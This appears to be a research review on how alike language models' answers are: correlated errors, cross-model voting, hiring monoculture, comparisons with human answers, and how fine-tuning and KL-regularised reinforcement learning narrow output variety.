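At 92% accuracy, a model makes only about 32 errors in 400 pairs, so a few mislabelled pairs could account for a good part of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation in their panel of small models, but that panel is less sensitive to label errors. They also adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' failures, and the correlation among the leading models stayed at 0.47. This is a poor measure of difficulty because small and leading models rarely fail on the same pairs (their errors correlate at 0.07).

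Given that low figure, mixing strong and weak models could make a panel more independent. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, while the three newest models alone reached 93.3%. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

### Where voting still helps

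Self-consistency, the majority vote over repeated samples of one model, corrects occasional errors but not a misconception that appears in most samples. Asking several different models may avoid this problem. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem and compared two ways of choosing among them. Self-consistency picked Qwen's most common answer. Cross-model consensus picked the answer with the most support from three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which had solved the problem without seeing Qwen's work. The last column gives the share of problems for which at least one of the twelve solutions was right.

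| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Cross-model consensus | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

Unanimous answers were also usually right in mathematics. When all four models answered MATH-500 directly, they agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, they agreed on only 13% of the questions and were right on 77% of those.

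The difference depends on whether wrong answers scatter. A maths problem has countless possible wrong answers, so two models that go astray usually finish with different numbers. Liu's model of this separates the chance that everyone is wrong from the chance that everyone gives the *same* wrong answer. For k advisers who are each wrong with probability q, and whose errors have correlation φ,

P(all wrong) = the product of (qc + j)/(c + j) for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1, where c = 1/φ − 1.

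Let s be the probability that an adviser who is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. The chance of a unanimous mistake is sᵏ times P(all wrong). Suppose four advisers are each wrong 30% of the time. All four would be wrong on 0.8% of questions if their errors were independent, but on 12.3% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, they all give the same wrong answer 8.1% of the time if s is 0.9, but only 0.1% of the time if s is 0.3. When s is 0.3, they disagree on almost all the questions that all four get wrong.

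In Liu's data, the four models were unanimously wrong on six of the 198 GPQA questions and, by one count, on none of the 530 pooled MATH-500 and AIME problems. On two of the six, the models' answers were correct but in a form that the grading program rejected. The other four were real mistakes with a common cause. In one, every model gave an enthalpy per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram.

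Liu's largest gain was six extra problems out of 30, and part of it may come from consulting better models. When the four models answered AIME 2024 directly, the panel scored 70%. Leaving out either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%, while leaving out either Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Liu also compared panels of different models with repeated samples at equal average accuracy. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

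Chen (2026) is more sceptical in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* He formed every trio from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On hard questions the vote was on average 10 points worse, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When he matched models for accuracy, a mixed panel beat repeated samples of the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Voting is therefore most useful to someone who has several models of similar quality and no way to tell which is best.

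Chen also counted questions that every model got wrong, where voting cannot help. On MATH-500, all 67 models in his largest pool failed on 17 of 330 problems, more than twice as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. This is hard to reconcile with Liu's finding that twelve attempts by Qwen alone included a right answer for 98.6% of the problems on that test. Strict grading probably explains some of the 17 failures. Liu's scores raise a similar doubt, because his panel got 46% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, while Chen measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone.

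The form of the question also changes the result. Chen gave models the GPQA science questions as multiple choice and then with the options removed. With options, at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 questions, perhaps sometimes by luck. Without options, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. Multiple choice makes it rarer for all models to be wrong, but it also limits the wrong models to the same few answers. Yes-or-no questions are the extreme case, because any two wrong answers must match. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. The officer's question about the consultation is also yes-or-no.

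### When every employer uses the same model

Shared errors do further harm when many organisations use the models that make them to decide about the same people. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), before chat assistants were common. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) is about the people who are rejected everywhere as a result.

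Kim and colleagues tested both concerns with their résumé ratings. In their simulation, firms with the same job description each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% still got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job.

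The results were less one-sided once each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Firms that all used a single model did the worst job of hiring the applicants human raters had scored highest. Firms did best when they used the newest model from each company, because those models' accuracy outweighed their greater overlap with one another. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more under a single model, because those it ranked highly received many offers and could choose among them.

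Applying to more firms helped applicants less when all the firms used the same model. When firms ranked people at random, an applicant who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm. With a shared model, the applicant was only about twice as likely, because the same model evaluated every application.

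## How alike are models' answers when many answers are acceptable?

Researchers can measure how similar models' replies are even when a request, such as one for a high street slogan, has no single correct answer. Deciding how much similarity to expect is harder, because any two sensible slogans for the same street have something in common, whoever writes them.

### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how alike models' answers are. It collected 26,000 open-ended English requests that users had typed to GPT-4 models and chose 100 of them for testing. More than 70 models answered each of these 50 times. The average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

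Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. In another test, Jiang and colleagues took 1,250 answers to a request from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. They would all come from one model if each model's answers were distinct, and from about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable, as in a random draw of 50 answers. The average of eight is closer to the result for distinct models. The equivalent count for 25 human writers is unknown.

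Some of the requests are also more open than others. One asks for a blurb introducing an invented religion, and the answer could say almost anything. Another asks what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, and good answers should overlap because chemistry limits them.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements of responses, 25 for each item, and people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Automated judges, including the reward models used in preference tuning, matched the average human rating less well on answers that people rated about equally. A reward model that consistently prefers one of several equally good answers could train a model to stop giving the others. But part of the mismatch is statistical, because when answers differ little in quality, noise in the ratings lowers the correlation for any judge.

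### A stricter comparison

Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline for measuring how alike models' answers to the same request are. A blurb for a religion and a paragraph about oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two answers to the same request will look alike by comparison, even if two strangers wrote them.

Jiang and colleagues shared responses from 43 of the models with other researchers, who have since reanalysed them. These researchers compared pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river and another in which it is a thief. For 50 requests, they used a clustering program to group the embeddings and paired answers from different groups. For 15 requests, they used a language model to label the main idea of each answer. The median similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second,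 so even answers with different ideas come close to the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different ideas, by labelling | 54% | 20% |

The figures in the top row come from Jiang and colleagues, who used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Their figures under ordinary sampling were at least as high. Pairs of answers from one model therefore score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and the shared request alone does not explain the difference.

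The table also allows a rough estimate of how often a model repeats an idea. If every pair of answers that shares an idea scores above 0.8, then between 43% and 52% of all pairs must share an idea for 61% to score that high. If some same-idea pairs score lower, the share must be higher. For comparison, a model that chose evenly between two ideas each time would repeat itself in half of all pairs. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because the different-idea pairs come from the pooled answers of all 43 models, and one model's phrasing habits could push its own pairs above 0.8 even when their ideas differ.

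Neither group compared the models with people answering the same requests, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The group that did the reanalysis tried to collect human answers to three requests through a crowdsourcing site, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses and did not use them as a baseline.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on 6 October 2026. In the current version, they acknowledge that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variation in creative writing.

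### Is time a river?

The paper's most quoted example is a request for a metaphor involving time. In the original text, 1,250 answers from 25 models formed two primary clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. The revised text describes two visually prominent regions rather than two primary clusters.

The softer wording is more accurate because the claim is based on a two-dimensional plot of points that lie in a space of many dimensions. When the critics made similar plots from new responses by 15 models, the two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Standard clustering methods found more than two groups in both the new and the original responses.

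The critics also sorted 2,150 of the original answers by what each compares time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them. The second most common comparison was to a thief, in 4.5%, and weaving appeared in 3.3%. The answers contained 144 different comparisons. The critics conclude that the models have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of others.

That tail is thinner than it looks because one model answered with brainstormed lists, and its 50 responses supplied more than a third of all the comparisons. Without that model, 78 different comparisons remain, and the river accounts for roughly 83% of the total. Even if the other 77 shared the remainder equally, the effective number of answers would be only about 3.3. The critics are right that the answers do not form two clusters, but a single dominant metaphor is little better for someone who wants a fresh one.

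The example is still not typical. The critics asked their 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, and each model's answers were more alike on time than on any other topic. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that a language model could classify, and the effective number of ideas averaged 3.3.

People's metaphors for time might not vary much more. Heraclitus compared the world to a river 2,500 years ago, and English speakers often describe time as flowing or passing. A model that compares time to a river in nine of ten answers may have collapsed, or it may be giving the comparison that most people would give. Human answers to the same request are needed to tell which.

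### One word at a time

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the trouble with embeddings by asking for answers short enough for a program to match exactly. Parikh gave 105 models from more than twenty developers the same 96 requests, almost all of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each request eight times in separate conversations.

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers from all models. In the median category, the top answer made up 58%. Models chose oak as the tree 95% of the time, hammer as the tool 95% and rose as the flower 92%. Answers varied more in categories where no example stands out, and the most common virtue, honesty, made up only 23%. When models were asked to pick a word, 46% of the 816 answers were "serendipity" and 5% were "apple", the next most common.

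When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second one. When they were asked for an inventor, 95% of the answers other than Edison were Tesla, and when they were asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

Parikh tested several explanations that would make the result less interesting:

- **The one-word limit.** Without it, oak still led with 95%. Names were an exception, since the favourite painter changed from Picasso to Van Gogh.
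- **Small models.** The 87 models from large developers were slightly more concentrated than the full set.
- **Common words.** If models chose among the answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, the top answer would average 12% of the total. It actually averaged 63%. "Serendipity" is one of the rarest words that any model picked.

To compare models, Parikh scores each answer by its *surprisal*, which is low when the other models often give the same answer and high when they rarely do. If the other models gave N answers in a category, c of them matched this one, and V is the number of distinct answers, the surprisal in bits is

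s = −log₂((c + 1)/(N + V)).

Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite when no other model gave the same answer. An answer scores about 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it and about 3 bits if an eighth do, so each extra bit means the answer is half as common. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average score across all categories, at 1.00, and Microsoft's small model Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30. General-purpose assistants from the major companies were mostly near the bottom, and lightly tuned or role-play models were mostly near the top.

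A model can get a high score by varying its answers at random or by giving the same unusual answer every time. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, while most of its rivals named cheddar and apples. If fifty councils all used Claude Fable 5, these unusual answers would add no variety among them.

Reasoning made the answers more conventional. In the 25 models where Parikh could switch off step-by-step reasoning, the average surprisal was 2.10 bits without it and 1.54 with it. For 22 of the 25, answers were closer to the other models' with reasoning on, which is the usual setting. Naming a tree doesn't require reasoning, so the models can't have agreed on oak because several arguments led to it. Perhaps reasoning first makes models more likely to choose the most typical example.

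The census establishes that models share defaults even when nothing in the question favours one answer, and it does so without a similarity threshold. But few people would mind that every assistant names an oak, and one-word answers can't show whether longer ones differ in tone, argument or plot.

### Would people also say oak?

Parikh compares the models' answers with those from a survey in which American students listed as many members of a category as they could. The comparison uses only each student's first response.

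| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the top answer (20 categories) | 69% | 36% |
| Share naming an oak as the tree | 95% | 31% |
| Answers with a share above 5% (20 categories) | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Effective number of answers (14 categories) | 2.2 | 8.9 |

For the bottom row, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, because each student also counted once. Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. At least one person had given the same answer as 92% of the models' votes, so the models' choices were rarely strange. But models rarely gave people's less common answers. For example, 14% of the students named an orange as their first fruit, compared with only 3 of 828 model answers.

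The pattern reversed when the task was to name a country. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models' answers varied among Japan, France, Canada and others. People's answers depend on their lives, and students at American universities live in the same country but may have grown up around different trees. A worldwide sample would presumably have named many countries, and Parikh expects a broader population to give more varied answers in general.

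The comparison has other weaknesses. The students answered around 2004 and were making a list, so their first word may differ from the one they would have given if asked for only one. Wording also matters. The models answered "diamond" 30% of the time when prompted for a gemstone, but 88% of the time when prompted for "a precious stone", the survey's wording. Parikh therefore reran the six categories whose wording differed, though only on 44 models. The 20 shared categories also tend to have an obvious top answer, and some of the 105 models are related, with 16 belonging to the GPT family. An effective number of 2.2 against 8.9 is good evidence of a large difference on this task, but the exact ratio would probably change with a matched survey.

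### People and models answering the same requests

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* adds the human comparison that the original study lacked. It uses 390 requests in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to help train chatbots. Most of the requests had about three human answers. The researchers had 23 open models answer each request 50 times and measured how similar the answers were, using the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

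Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, while answers from two different people averaged 0.657. This comparison makes people look more varied because it sets one model against several authors. The researchers defend it by arguing that most people hear from many others but consult a single assistant, which is a reasonable way to think about the effect on users. Comparing different models is a fairer test of whether models are more alike than people. Answers from different models averaged 0.750, which is 0.093 above the human figure and less than half the 0.200 gap in the first comparison.

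The people saw the same requests as the models, so the requests alone do not explain why the models' answers were more alike. Differences in style may explain part of it. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's and probably more uniform in layout, and both could raise their similarity even if the ideas were just as varied.

The researchers checked for this in two ways. When they cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and different people was 0.134 in a second embedding space, almost the same as the 0.143 for full answers. They also measured overlap without an embedding, as the fraction of all distinct four-character strings in two texts that appear in both. The overlap was 0.275 for one model and 0.133 for people, and the 500-character limit hardly changed it. However, cutting a long answer leaves only its introduction, which may be the most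 formulaic part, while short human answers stay whole. Both checks also covered only repeated answers from one model, so the smaller gap for different models was measured in just one embedding space.

Three answers per request is a small sample of human variety, but averaging over 390 requests largely makes up for that. If some volunteers had pasted in text from a chatbot, the human answers would look more alike than they really are, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

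Different models' answers were more alike than different people's answers in 12 of the 13 languages. Basque was the exception. A low similarity score can reflect incoherent text as well as a wider range of ideas, and it is unclear which explains the Basque result. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages they had barely learned, and such text varies widely. Across languages, the gap in similarity between a single model's answers and people's answers was larger where the model was better at translating into the language.

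### How much of the available information do models give?

Requests for information fall between open and checkable questions. Each claim in an answer can be true or false, but a short answer about the Falklands War must omit most of the subject, and many selections of claims would be acceptable. Similarity scores are a poor measure of what an answer omits, so *What and Whose Knowledge?* counts claims instead.

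The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 wordings per topic based on real users' questions. Some topics were general, such as marriage or nuclear weapons, and others were specific to one of 12 countries. They split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million separate claims, roughly 40 per response, and measured how varied the claims were. They did the same for web search results, which they treated as a lower bound on the variety available.

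Every model gave less varied information than a Google search. Even GPT-5, the most varied model, was at least 18.7% less varied than Google, according to the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the results, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, which *What and Whose Knowledge?* calls counterintuitive, since a larger model should hold more knowledge. Giving a model documents to draw on before it answered could increase the variety. On country-specific topics, what the models had learned in training matched English-language sources better than sources in the local language.

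A search has an advantage in this comparison because its results come from many authors, while one model wrote all the answers. Some of the extra variety on the web may also be error, rumour or propaganda that a good assistant ought to omit. The 18.7% therefore measures how much narrower the information is, and finding out how much of the loss matters would require checking the missing claims. The bias towards English sources is harder to defend as good editing, because it removes what local people have written about their own country.

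### Are newer models more varied?

*What and Whose Knowledge?* found that the variety of claims increased substantially over three years of model releases. In the census, by contrast, the answers of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to other models' answers from one release to the next. GPT's surprisal fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude's surprisal also fell until Opus 4.5, then partly recovered to 1.67 for Opus 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, although Opus 5.5 dropped back to 1.35. DeepSeek's scores went up and down.

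Across all six companies, the models showed a weak decline in variety (a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal). When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. Parikh concludes that there is no general trend.

On metaphors, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805 across the 15 models in the reanalysis, about the level Jiang and colleagues reported. Several of the 15 were released in late 2025 or 2026, so the average should have fallen if the newest generation had solved the problem.

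These findings are compatible. A newer model may mention more facts about the Falklands War, particularly if its answers depend more on how the question is worded, and still name an oak when asked for a tree. In the census, the decline was sharpest in categories with a strong favourite, where the companies' oldest models averaged 1.04 bits and their newest 0.48. Variety in information and variety in preferences need to be measured separately, because an improvement in one is not evidence of an improvement in the other.

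Both kinds of sameness can change. Parikh found that three open models moved towards shared answers mostly during supervised fine-tuning, and the critics of the Hivemind paper increased measured diversity by rewording the request.

### How large is the effect?

Several of the studies used the same embedding model, so their figures share a scale. The figures for unrelated requests and for different ideas are medians from English requests, and the rest are averages over 13 languages, so small differences between rows mean little.

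| Pairs of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Models answering unrelated requests | 0.11 |
| Different people, same request | 0.66 |
| Models giving different ideas, same request | 0.70–0.72 |
| Different models, same request | 0.75 |
| One model asked repeatedly | 0.86 |

About three-quarters of the rise in similarity from 0.11 at the top of the table to 0.86 at the bottom already appears when different people answer the same request, so most of the rise isn't due to AI. An average above 0.8 sounds like near-total uniformity mainly because readers compare it with zero.

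When one model is asked the same question repeatedly, its answers are clearly more alike than those from a group of people. This holds in every language tested, in three embedding spaces and in a simple count of shared strings. Answers from different models are also more alike than people's answers, but the difference is smaller and fewer checks support it. Switching assistants therefore adds some variety, though less than asking another person.

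The census shows what the difference means in practice, which similarity scores don't. If a top answer has a 69% share among models, two randomly chosen models will both give it almost half the time (0.69 × 0.69). At the 36% share found among people, two people would both give it about one time in eight. If assistants repeated slogans as often as they repeat trees and tools, two councils that consulted different assistants would often get the same slogan. But there are far more possible slogans than one-word answers, and no study has yet compared current commercial models with a large, verified group of people on creative requests like this. The evidence supports a substantial loss of variety on simple choices and a moderate loss, of uncertain size, on longer answers.

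## What in training narrows a model's answers, and can it be undone?

Post-training is the obvious place to look for the cause of this sameness, because it makes some answers more probable than others. In open models that researchers can test after each stage, the largest loss of variety usually comes when the model learns to imitate example answers, before the later stages of post-training. In theory, those later stages can also turn a small preference for one answer into the loss of most alternatives. Users can recover some of the lost variety by asking differently, and developers can recover some by changing the training.

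### Reward with a penalty for change

Reinforcement learning gives each answer a numerical reward and adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more probable. In mathematics the reward may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For slogans or advice it usually comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences. A model that pursues reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

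E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is an answer and r(y) is its reward. The starting model gives y probability π_ref(y), and the model in training gives it probability π(y). E is the average over answers drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty.

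The best possible π has a simple form. Because r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the whole objective equals −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]. Apart from a constant, that is −β times the divergence between π and the distribution

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

A divergence is smallest when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the optimum. Its probability for each answer is the starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

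Suppose the council's assistant starts with three slogans for the high street, at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. With β = 0.05, the three factors are e²⁰, e¹⁸ and e¹⁸. Dividing each by e¹⁸ leaves 7.39, 1 and 1, and multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives weights of 3.69, 0.3 and 0.2. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The second slogan's probability has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.07, although it scored only 0.1 below the first.

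| | First slogan | Second slogan | Third slogan | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| β = 0.01 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1.0 |

If all three slogans had the same reward, their probabilities would all be multiplied by the same factor, and the rescaling would cancel it. The probabilities would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever the value of β. Something similar happens in mathematics, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1. If two correct solutions start at 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one at 0.2, a weak penalty nearly eliminates the wrong one and leaves the others at about 0.625 and 0.375. Variety falls only because the wrong solution has become rare, since the correct ones are still in a ratio of five to three.

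### Why the optimum often has one peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a narrow model is often the optimal solution to the training objective developers set. The objective includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If the rewards are equal, training preserves the answers' original ratio, so a correct answer that was rare stays rare relative to the common one, even if developers weaken the penalty.

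When rewards and starting probabilities both differ, the most probable answer after training depends on β, the strength of the penalty. Suppose one slogan starts at 0.2 and scores 1.0, while another starts at 0.5 and scores 0.9. They end up equally probable only when β = 0.1/ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.11. Above that value the slogan that started at 0.5 is more probable, and below it the higher-scoring one is. With three good answers, there may be no value of β that makes them all equally probable. Some developers reverse the two distributions in the penalty, hoping to cover more answers, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that this version can also have a single-peaked optimum.

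*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in a much stricter sense of collapse than the one used here. Its proof starts from the same formula and shows that any answer with some probability at the start keeps some at the optimum. This rules out a model that can give only one answer, but the probability of a second answer can still be one in 10⁴³, too low for users to ever see it in practice.

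GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reply with either 1 or 2, with full reward for either number if the format was right. Across several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which had the higher starting probability. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio, and the runs that settled on 2 moved away from it. Chance probably played a part, since training uses limited samples and a number that happens to come up more often also earns more reward.

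*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. On this account, the penalty only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning to prevent it. In the task with two numbers, always replying 1 earns the same average reward as any mixture of 1 and 2, so maximising average reward does nothing to prevent collapse.

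### Raters' taste for familiar text

Rewards for open questions come from human judgements, and people may favour the answer they find most familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and regard it as a basic cause of mode collapse. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y),

plus noise. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and the starting model's log-probability stands in for how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

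π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If the three slogans are equally useful, the last factor cancels, and training raises their starting probabilities to the power γ and rescales them to sum to 1. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole answers. With γ = 3, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Equally useful slogans would keep their starting probabilities if there were no preference for familiar text, but any such preference makes the most likely slogan even more likely.

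To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more predictable response tended to be rated more helpful overall. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another, and both estimates were statistically significant.

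However, predictable answers may also be clearer or better organised, even in pairs matched on correctness, so some of the estimated bias could be good judgement. The researchers also measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the estimates of α can't be used to calculate γ for a real model. The estimates are decent evidence that the bias exists but weak evidence of how much variety it removes.

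### Which stage removes most variety?

The reward formula applies to preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but not to supervised fine-tuning, which comes earlier and has no reward. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers, so it can also narrow a model's answers when the examples resemble one another.

Some open projects publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Parikh gave three such series the 96 one-word requests from the census, 20 times each, and scored their answers against those of the 105 census models. The scores below are in bits of surprisal, and lower scores mean more conventional answers.

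| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the largest difference in every series. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23% to 54% at that stage. The later stages changed little, and in Tülu they moved the answers slightly away from those of other models.

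Part of the first drop does not reflect preferences, because a base model may not name a tree at all until fine-tuning teaches it to answer. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities each model gave to about six leading answers in every category. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened preferences that pretraining had already created. Base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, though the favourite's share of the probability given to these leading answers rose from 0.44 to 0.58.

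The word "serendipity" may be an exception. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 attempts to pick a word. After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, and later training stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of those, a simulated tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". Parikh treats this as a correlation and hasn't tested whether removing the examples would stop the model from favoring the word.

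### Can examples create a new favourite?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the effect of individual examples. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about topics unrelated to the five test topics, which taught it only the form of a metaphor. For four of the five test topics, one comparison was then clearly the most common in the model's answers, although none of those comparisons had appeared in the examples.

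Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic to the fine-tuning data. When it used the model's most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison reached only 1% to 12%. The implausible metaphors, all about food, did not become common answers. A model fine-tuned on "Time is a sandwich" still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

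Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up suggests a weaker conclusion, because the model learned the implausible metaphor for time after training on five to seven copies. Seven copies are about 0.7% of their small dataset, equivalent to some 15,000 examples in a set of two million. A single odd example won't create a new default, but a developer who trains on another model's output could easily repeat that model's habits thousands of times.

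### How the training data changes the result

Karouzos and colleagues compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. The Think version learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. RL-Zero, in six variants, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

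| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during supervised fine-tuning, probably because the examples came from only two models. Instruct was trained from the fine-tuned Think model, after the 62% loss, and training on broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The Instruct row doesn't show this recovery because preference tuning then removed much of it. Further training can therefore reverse some narrowing, which the single-example tests on metaphors would not have suggested.

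RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it learned less. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its variants were right on the first attempt 49% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge chose stories by Think and Instruct over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but chose RL-Zero's over the base model's only about half the time.

Some of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss in variety remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among correct answers.

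Think's answers lost even more variety on prompts about contested topics, with a 78% fall on the PRISM dataset. Think's answers still contradicted one another quite often by an automatic measure, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected different positions or incoherence. Instruct's answers became more alike in both position and wording.

Other work gives preference tuning a larger role. According to Parikh's summary, Mingyi Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) traces one model's repetition to that stage. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) report that, on tasks that require random output, supervised fine-tuning first fixes the model on a distribution already present in the base model, and preference tuning then settles it further within that distribution.

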